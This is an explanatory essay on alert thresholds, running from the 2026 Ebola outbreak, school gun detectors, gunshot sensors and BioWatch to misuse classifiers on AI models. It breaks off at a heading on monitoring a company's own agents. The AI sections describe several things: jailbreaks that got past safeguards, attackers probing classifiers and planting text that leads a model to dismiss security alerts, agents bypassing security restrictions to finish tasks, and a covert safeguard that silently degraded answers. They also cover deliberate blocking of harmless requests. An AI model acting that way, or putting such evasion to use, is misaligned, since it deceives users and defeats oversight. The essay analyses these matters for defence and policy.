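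People near the outbreak noticed something wrong well before the authorities did. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) quotes a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had caused widespread fear since 30 March in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri. The Red Cross report, written on 16 May after the declaration, is evidence that residents were alarmed in March, but not that anyone had told the health authorities. Some of the deaths may not have been from Ebola.

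The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs Congo's national biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that a laboratory tested the first samples on 30 April and got negative results for Ebola. Other accounts date the first samples to 5 May, when WHO received an alert about an unknown, often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO's country office had seen reports of the deaths on social media. A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May, and the institute in Kinshasa confirmed the virus by 15 May.

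The alert came 36 days after fear first became widespread, and the declaration followed ten days later. WHO described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives for these are 19 days apart.

### Did a threshold cause the delay?

Different things went wrong before and after 5 May, but there is no evidence that software scored the deaths in Ituri below its alert threshold in either period.

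Before the alert, the main problem was missing data. Doctors who diagnose malaria don't report suspected Ebola, so the cases weren't counted. WHO and Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, both attribute this to health workers' low suspicion of Ebola, and WHO adds that influenza-like illnesses and mosquito-borne or similar viruses were circulating at the same time.

Doctors also apply a threshold when they decide whether Ebola seems likely enough to request a test. A high threshold is reasonable for a single patient with a fever in Ituri, because the fever is almost always something else. The evidence for Ebola was the cluster of deaths across clinics, homes and funerals, which no individual doctor could see. Lowering a software threshold could not have helped until somebody recorded those deaths together.

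After 5 May, WHO and the Congolese authorities had been alerted, and laboratory testing became the main obstacle. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 early samples on GeneXpert, an automated machine found across Congo, and all were negative. The machine's Ebola test detects only the Zaire strain.

Muyembe told Reuters that the laboratory then set the negative samples aside when it should have sent them to Kinshasa for wider testing. They later arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C and in quantities too small for a full set of tests. Muyembe runs the institute that should have received them, so this is one side's account, but WHO's notice confirms the negative tests in Bunia and the positive ones in Kinshasa.

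Those 20 negative tests should have given little reassurance. Fifteen of Congo's 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks involved the Zaire strain. Suppose an official thought it equally likely that the Mongbwalu deaths were Ebola or something else. The negative tests practically rule out the Zaire strain, but not the other strains, which caused one of the 16 earlier outbreaks. The odds of a non-Zaire Ebola outbreak are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. That is higher than the 4% at which the invented ministry sends a $20,000 team, and the next step here was only to fly a box of samples to Kinshasa.

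Getting samples out of Ituri was also hard. Only laboratories in Kinshasa and rebel-controlled Goma could identify other strains. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026), WHO officials said cancelled flights made it difficult to move material between Bunia and Kinshasa. It is unclear how much of the eight-day gap between the alert and the field investigation was due to travel, insecurity or waiting for test results.

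MSF Access's *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) attributes the delay to a combination of causes. Laboratories lacked reliable power, trained staff and sample transport. Funding for new tests tends to arrive during an outbreak and disappear afterwards. GeneXpert machines run only the manufacturer's own kits, so no other company could supply a Bundibugyo test for the machines already in place.

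### Signals that nobody resolved

Other alerts in the region had ended much as the one in Ituri nearly did. BEACON, a surveillance programme at Boston University, publishes reports of possible outbreaks from open sources. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, list four clusters or suspected cases from March and April that resembled Ebola:

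- a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the province south of Ituri, for which officials never published laboratory results
- a death with bleeding in Kasaï province, where an Ebola test was reportedly negative
- 35 cases and five deaths in Burundi, near the Congolese border, with negative tests for more than 200 pathogens
- three suspected cases in South Sudan, with negative tests for Ebola and three other viruses

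None of the four clusters was in Ituri, and the researchers don't claim that any of them belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak. Most such clusters turn out to be caused by common diseases, but nobody publicly established a cause for any of the four.

BEACON reported all four clusters within weeks, so the threshold for noticing them was low enough. But there was no rule for what to do after a negative test. When routine tests are negative, a health ministry could require samples from any cluster with severe bleeding or unexplained deaths to be sent to a laboratory with broader tests. In this region, that would have added perhaps three sets of samples in two months, since Burundi had already sent its own to Kinshasa for sequencing.

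After the declaration, officials followed up suspected cases much more thoroughly. Between 18 May and 28 August, WHO (2026) identified 76 Ebola-related signals in 23 countries and territories. Investigation and laboratory tests ruled out 70 and confirmed the other six, a positive predictive value of 8%. About 12 false alarms for each real event is a small burden at the height of an Ebola epidemic.

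## Thresholds in attack detection

Unlike a virus, an attacker can sometimes find out the alert threshold and may then stay below it. A detector's past sensitivity therefore predicts its future sensitivity less reliably for attacks than for outbreaks. The false positive rate is steadier because it depends mostly on ordinary people, who have no reason to avoid the detector.

### Attackers who adapt to the threshold

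Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It raises alarms for 90 of those 100 and for 500 of the harmless items. Suppose attackers learn what the ten missed bombs had in common, and half of the attackers start packing their bombs that way. The scanner's sensitivity then falls from 90% to 45% and its positive predictive value from 15% to 8%, but its false positive rate stays at 5%. The operator would see 545 alarms instead of 590, a drop that could be mistaken for normal variation.

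Dillon and colleagues, who modelled airport passenger screening for the US Transportation Security Administration, note that an attacker can also switch from the passenger checkpoint to another route, such as checked baggage or an insider. A checkpoint may find few weapons because attackers are staying away, using another route or getting through undetected, and operators can't tell which from the number of finds.

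A known, fixed threshold is the easiest to evade. Suppose a company's software raises an alert when a computer sends more than 10 gigabytes out of the network in a day. A thief who knows this can take 9.9 gigabytes every day and never trigger an alert. If the software instead picks a new threshold each day, at random between 5 and 15 gigabytes, taking 9.9 gigabytes carries a 49% risk of an alert each day. The thief can then safely take only 5 gigabytes a day, about half as much as before.

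Varying the threshold usually causes some extra false alarms, because low-threshold days add more than high-threshold days remove. A running total such as CUSUM also helps, since it can detect a small daily theft that no single day's figure would reveal.

Operators also keep thresholds secret. Dillon and colleagues published only general lessons from their airport work because the details of screening are sensitive. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, since attackers can test a system with harmless actions or buy the same product and study it. Companies that run misuse classifiers on AI models face similar probing. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

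The table compares four kinds of attack detection.

| System | What crosses the threshold | First response | What the alerts turned out to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion alerts | A match with an attack pattern, or an unusual score | An analyst reads the alert | 11 successful attacks and 115 million alerts in four years at one centre |
| Gun detection on school cameras | The estimated likelihood that an object is a gun | Staff look at the image | Under 1% of forwarded alerts needed police |
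| Gunshot sensors | A sound classified as gunfire | Police drive to the location | 8% to 20% were confirmed shootings in New York |
| BioWatch air sensors | Genetic material matching a listed organism | Officials confer | About 150 detections, none of them an attack |

### Network alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre receives alerts from many tools, each with its own threshold. The first response takes little effort because an analyst only has to read the alert. Later steps, such as disconnecting a server, can halt a company's work.

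*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined four years of network alerts at one security operations centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, 115 million in all, and had 11 successful attacks. Even if each attack had set off a thousand alerts, only about one alert in 10,000 would have come from a successful attack. At a minute each, an average day's alerts would take about 1,300 hours to read.

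Most of the other alerts came from real attacks that failed or from "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected suspicious behaviour that had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own machines. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security staff, who reported very high false-alarm rates and attributed many of the false alarms to benign triggers.

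Most alerts are false because intrusions are rare, as in Axelsson's example, but raising the threshold does little to reduce alerts from benign activity. An administrator's scan can look just as suspicious as an intruder's, so the analyst needs to know that the administrator planned it. The centre could exempt that administrator's account from the rule, but an attacker who stole the account would then be exempt too.

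Machine learning can do some of the sorting. DeepCASE, a system that Van Ede and colleagues presented in 2022, groups related security events so that analysts can judge them together. In tests it cut manual work by about 90% and underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.001% of events. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, an error rate of 0.001% would mean nearly 290 misjudged alerts a year. The centre had only about three successful attacks a year, so a tool this accurate could still miss all of them.

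Analysts also use language models in this work. *LLMs in the SOC*, a 2025 study, followed 45 analysts for ten months and examined the 3,090 questions they asked a model. They mostly wanted help understanding technical data, such as unfamiliar commands, and help with their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so analysts may now delegate more.

There is still little evidence about how AI advice changes analysts' decisions. Chowdhury and Tanvir, whose cost model set a threshold for escalating alerts, wrote in 2026 that few studies had examined how displayed confidence affects escalation. They have proposed a trial with real analysts but have not run it.

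If a model can read an alert for a few cents, the cost-loss rule justifies a much lower threshold for that first reading. Analysts then see only the alerts the model passes on. But attackers write some of the text the model reads, including file names and messages, and can try to word it so that the model dismisses the alert.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert's software to look for guns in security camera footage. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates how likely a threat is, and Omnilert's staff review the images that meet a set threshold before passing any on to the school district. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other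 staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for information.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The district's timeline for that evening is short:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
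- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him. The officers later showed him the picture from the alert. WMAR, a local television station, reports that several officers concluded the object looked more like a bag than a weapon.

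Maryland's inspector general for education reported the following month, and The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text, and the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained principals in person, but investigators could not verify this because it produced no attendance logs.

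According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the investigators also found that the district loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved. Cancelling the alert stopped the official procedure but didn't remove the image from anybody's phone, so the principal could still pass it on as if it were current.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators. In *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers propose a more direct safeguard. The police dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers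 would have to check an alert's status before sending officers.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three of his friends filed a lawsuit in the county's circuit court against Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. They want damages and an order barring the schools from using such software until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review.

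### How often the gun detector is wrong

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews explains that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require notifying the police. Some of the rest were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all were software errors.

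According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. If the software were well calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that probability would involve a gun. One alert can't show that it is poorly calibrated, and the 90% and under-1% figures count different things, but the gap between them is a good reason for the district to compare past probabilities with outcomes. If the lawsuit's figure is correct, only a threshold above 90% would have stopped this alert, and that might also have suppressed alerts about real guns.

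The inspector general found that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object near hip or pocket level, and not to the crisp packet alone. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. Even a system that ignores race can make more errors for some groups than others, and testing for that would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

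Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, which was using its software. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student there. An injured student alleges that the software failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. The court has not ruled on these claims. Lowering the threshold can't help much if a camera never gets a clear view of a gun.

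### Gunshot sensors and two ways to count a true alert

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses microphones across a neighbourhood to detect and locate gunfire. When the company's software and reviewers classify a sound as a gunshot, the police get an alert and send officers. The threshold therefore depends partly on a reviewer's judgement of a recording, and the company, not the police, applies it.

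*CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined what officers found when they responded to alerts. Of 50,176 alerts, 41,830 had an outcome recorded by police, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun-related crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

New York City's comptroller, its elected financial auditor, found similar results in *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed* (2024), which put the share of alerts that identified confirmed shootings at 13%. Smart Cities Dive reports that the 13% was for June 2023, when officers responded to 940 alerts, and that the share in the best month reviewed was 20%. In the worst month it was 8%.

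In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking disputes this way of counting, arguing that an alert is itself digital evidence that gunfire occurred. On that view, an alert isn't false merely because officers found nothing when they arrived.

The auditors' figures probably understate how often there was real gunfire, because someone may fire into the air and leave, or pick up the cartridge cases. But the company's approach uses the detector's own output as evidence that the detector was right. A fairer test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at known places and times, without telling the reviewers, and count the mistakes.

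The right definition also depends on how the alerts will be used. A city mapping gunfire needs to know whether a shot was fired, while a police commander deciding whether to send a patrol car needs to know how often officers find someone to help or arrest, or evidence to collect. The auditors' figures come closer to answering the commander's question. If 10.9% of visits find evidence of a gun crime and the rest achieve nothing, the visits are worthwhile only if a successful one is worth at least nine times the cost of a visit.

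According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the performance targets in the city's ShotSpotter contract focused on "missed incidents", and the company met them most of the time. The contract did not measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. A company that is held accountable for misses but not for false alarms has good reason to set a low threshold. The comptroller later made this point in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

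False alarms can also affect people who were nowhere near the sound. Chicago Office of Inspector General staff found recorded police stops linked to 2.1% of the responses to alerts. They identified another 1,366 stops that might be connected with ShotSpotter. In a sample, many of the officers' reports referred to the general number of alerts in the area rather than a particular alert. Many false alerts in a neighbourhood could therefore lead to more police stops there.

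### BioWatch and the attack that hasn't happened

BioWatch is a US programme, begun in 2003, to detect biological attacks. Collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, and laboratories test the filters for genetic material from a short list of dangerous organisms. The process takes up to 36 hours. If the genetic markers match, the laboratory declares a positive result, and officials discuss whether it indicates an attack. The most expensive response would be to give preventive medicine to a large part of a city.

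By 2014 the system had produced about 150 positive results, and none of them came from an attack. In September 2005, for example, on the weekend of a large anti-war march, sensors around the National Mall in Washington detected the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Officials found no sign of an attack, and the bacterium occurs naturally in animals and soil.

As with ShotSpotter, the operator and its critics disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security's chief medical officer wrote that laboratories had run more than seven million tests without a single false positive, because the material they detected really was in the air. But for a mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics, detecting a naturally occurring bacterium is still a false alarm. By the rule of three, 150 positive results without an attack suggest that at most about 2% of such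 results would come from an attack, so officials were right to want more evidence before treating a city.

BioWatch produced 150 false alarms in more than seven million tests, a rate of no more than about one in 47,000. Its sensitivity is much less certain. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack. Officials said that it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified the technical performance this required, so they had no standard for judging the test results.

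The tests were also limited because the department could not release live anthrax in a city, so it relied on test chambers and harmless substitutes. It also had computer simulations of attacks, but GAO found that none had been designed to combine the system's actual test results with the 10,000-casualty goal. GAO recommended against upgrading BioWatch until the department had established what the existing system could do.

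A faster replacement brings back the threshold problem. In 2021 GAO examined a plan to use sensors that monitor the air continuously and found that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals like those of a biological weapon. Programme officials hoped that software that recognises unusual patterns would reduce the false alarms, but nobody had developed it for use in a city. A higher threshold would also reduce them, but the department couldn't say how many attacks this would miss without knowing how strong a signal an attack would produce.

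### A real alarm that nobody acted on

At Kenwood, police responded to an alert that officials had cancelled. At the Y-12 nuclear site, guards who were used to hundreds of false alarms a month ignored a real one. Dillon and colleagues add that officers inside the uranium store heard the three intruders, one of them an 82-year-old nun, hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The intruders wanted only to splash blood on the building as a protest.

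The guards' guess was likely to be right. If the site had 300 false alarms a month and one real intrusion every ten years, only about one alarm in 36,000 would be real. But a theft of uranium could be catastrophic. At those odds, if sending someone to look costs $50, it is worthwhile whenever doing so would avert a loss of more than $1.8 million if the alarm were real. The hammering should also have raised the guards' estimate of the chance of an intrusion, because it was separate evidence that someone was there.

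The Y-12 alarm would count as a success for the detector, but the system as a whole missed the intrusion. A system's overall sensitivity is the share of intrusions that trigger an alarm multiplied by the share of those alarms that guards act on. If sensors detect 95% of intruders and guards respond to 20% of the alarms, the site stops at most 19% of intruders. A higher threshold could then protect the site better if guards responded to a larger share of the remaining alarms, as with tired outbreak investigators.

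People also switch alarms off. Cazares describes how an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain in 1987, killing 37 sailors. Somebody had turned off the audible alarm on the ship's radar-warning system because its frequent beeps were annoying, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.

Dillon and colleagues note that tests and mock attacks can usually show how often an alarm goes off, but the chance that a guard will ignore it is harder to estimate. An exercise that ended when the alarm sounded would have counted a break-in like the one at Y-12 as detected. Mock intrusions should therefore continue until guards reach the intruder, and guards shouldn't know in advance that one is planned.

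## Thresholds in monitoring AI models

A company that runs an AI model has to watch both the people who use it and the model itself. A user may ask for help with breaking into a computer network. A model working on an ordinary task may bypass a security restriction because that is the quickest way to finish. These problems need separate thresholds because the evidence, the response and the consequences of a false alarm differ.

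The table compares systems at two AI companies. Anthropic uses a set of misuse filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. OpenAI runs a monitor on its own coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software for its staff with little supervision.

| Part of the system | Misuse filters on Claude Fable 5 | Monitor on OpenAI's coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request and everything else the model reads | The full record of a finished session, including the model's reasoning and commands |
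| Score | A classifier's judgement of how harmful the request is | A category and a severity level, assigned by another AI model |
| Response | A weaker model answers instead | A person reviews the session |
| Cost of a false alarm | The user gets a worse answer | Staff time, and a colleague's session laid open to review |

Fable's filters act before the user gets an answer, so the alert and the response to it happen together. In hospitals and security centres, staff can handle only so many alerts, which limits how low the threshold can go. That limit doesn't apply to Fable, because false alarms affect its users rather than staff.

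### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, but released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects a request in these areas, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

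For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for an authorised security test | Block, until the company can tell which users to trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
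| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic uses a wide margin because classifiers make mistakes and some users try to trick them. With the margin, a harmful request that looks a little more innocent than usual still triggers the classifier. A user who finds a minor way past it will probably get answers only to requests that Anthropic would have been willing to answer anyway.

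The cost-loss rule leads to the same policy. Suppose Opus's weaker answer costs a user $1 in extra work, and stopping a serious attack prevents $10 million in damage. Anthropic should then block any request with more than a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to such an attack. No classifier can estimate probabilities that small, so the company has to decide instead which types of request to block and how wide a margin to leave around them.

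Passing the request to Opus keeps the harm from a false alarm low. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with these fallbacks on and ranked it four points ahead of Opus 4.8, which came second on its general index. A user who gets Opus therefore loses some quality but still gets an answer, which a refusal would not provide.

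Blocking Fable also averts less loss than an attack would cause, because only the help that Fable adds counts. If a free scanning tool would find the same flaw, blocking Fable prevents nothing. Anthropic therefore aims to block Fable only from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

### The launch and a hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It said they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests, because it wanted to release the model safely and quickly.

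An average of 5% can hide large differences between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus, so a biologist might have lost Fable in nearly every session while a novelist never noticed the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, though Fable soon answered it normally. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

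One safeguard gave users no notice. If a request concerned frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest models, Fable would still answer but would make its answer less useful. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that recent models can speed up their own development and that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the company's terms.

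Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads a non-profit research group, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, but considers the hidden one damaging.

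On 10 June Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so these requests now fall back to an Opus model like the others. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A plausible reason is that a visible notice shows people which requests trigger the safeguard, and they can reword a request until it passes. The company then has to block more similar requests to get the same protection.

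Hiding the safeguard also had a drawback for Anthropic. Users who don't know they got a weakened answer can't report a false alarm, so the company would have lost much of its evidence about how often the classifier was wrong. Although the safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, anyone who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate, and researchers using the model for benchmarks would have had the same doubt about their results.

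### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

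During the suspension, Anthropic tested what the bypass made possible. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. However, Anthropic was the company whose product the government had restricted, and it ran the tests after the order. On 12 June, officials had a report of a hole in the safeguards of an unusually capable model and no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

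The suspension was far more disruptive than the filters. If the number of sessions is steady, moving every session to another model for 19 days affects as many sessions as a 5% fallback rate does over 380 days. Doubling the fallback rate to 10% for a year would affect slightly fewer extra sessions than the suspension did. If a wider margin prevents even one such suspension a year, it may be worth the extra fallbacks, which gives the company a reason to block more harmless requests than the risk of attacks alone would justify. A way to verify users' nationality would also have helped, because most American users could then have kept their access.

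Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company did not say how many more. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier detects unreported ones. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

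### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons. Helpful and dangerous research often look alike; for example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

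On 7 August the company introduced a replacement classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients asking about laboratory results and students asking about cells should now rarely be switched away from Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

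An 85% cut could come from a better detector, a higher threshold or both. Anthropic describes both changes, saying that the classifier now distinguishes better between harmless and dual-use requests and that its boundary has moved to let more requests through. Only the miss rates before and after the change could separate the two effects. Anthropic reports that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no number. If the old classifier missed 10 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one missed 40, both would generally trigger, but the new one would let through four times as many harmful requests.

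Anthropic's current billing rules give some indirect evidence about false alarms. Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but not in cybersecurity, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, because anyone who sends thousands of variations to find the threshold has to pay for each one. Anthropic applies the charge where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, which implies that cybersecurity had a higher rate. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier also pays the charge.

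The classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads. A programmer can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote, for example in a downloaded file, and may not be able to tell which passage caused it.

### The missing miss rate

All these figures count blocked requests, so they provide very little information about harmful requests that got through. Suppose ten in every million sessions are serious attempts at misuse. At a 5% fallback rate, 50,000 sessions trigger a classifier. The company would see the same 5% whether the classifiers caught all ten attempts or none. Even if they caught all ten, 49,990 of the alerts would be false, and the positive predictive value would be one in 5,000.

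The evidence about misses comes from tests. When no one tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's cyberattack exercises. An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection, and Fable complied with none, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known bypass techniques. These results show that the classifiers catch ordinary requests and well-known tricks, but skilled attackers will look for new ones.

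Anthropic also paid outsiders to search for a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, people of similar skill could still find one as often as about every 330 hours, and a team of 25 would spend 1,000 hours in one working week. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass in a short initial test, but nobody had found one by the end of June.

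Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and similar models to identify false positives and to find attacks spread across many requests. Like a running total, this can reveal attacks that no check on a single request would detect. Reviewers could also use these records to estimate the live miss rate by examining a sample of the sessions that triggered no alert.

Outside evaluators can measure misses and false alarms on the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives refusals more weight, so it reflects a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It tests commercial models through their makers' own services, so the results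 should include the effects of those services' filters.

The index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it is easy to agree on the right answers. But Fable's safety margin mostly covers requests whose purpose is unclear. A classifier could therefore score well on the index and still often frustrate security professionals.

### A shared scale for bypasses

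After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. Its purpose is to give companies and governments a shared threshold for responding, since Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores each bypass on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
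- **Breadth:** how many different attacks does the same technique work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The result then resembles the cost-loss rule, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. The first two questions concern the size of the harm, and the other two concern how soon and how likely it is to happen.

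If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Assessors may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, they might raise it for a very dangerous technique known only to one trustworthy researcher, because a discoverability score of zero could make the total misleadingly low.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then would have been rated severe if no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would be rated zero. Severity levels therefore go out of date as other tools improve, and a technique may stop needing an emergency response within a year.

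By the company's own account, the Amazon report would have rated at or near zero, because every model the company tested could do the same. The recommendation would then have been not to suspend, which favors the company, and the company helped write the scale. Government assessors might have scored the report higher on 12 June, before anyone had compared Fable with weaker models. A scale like this narrows the disagreement to whether other tools could do the same, which testers can answer within days.

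A severity level becomes a threshold only when somebody commits to acting on it. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe class, and to notify the government of "significant" bypasses whether or not the law requires it. A government could also commit, for example, to restricting a model only at CJS-4 and asking for a fix within a set time at CJS-3. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades bypasses by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

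Any scale also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes it as much more transparent than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. But the channel doesn't pay for reports and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes.

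### Watching a company's own agents

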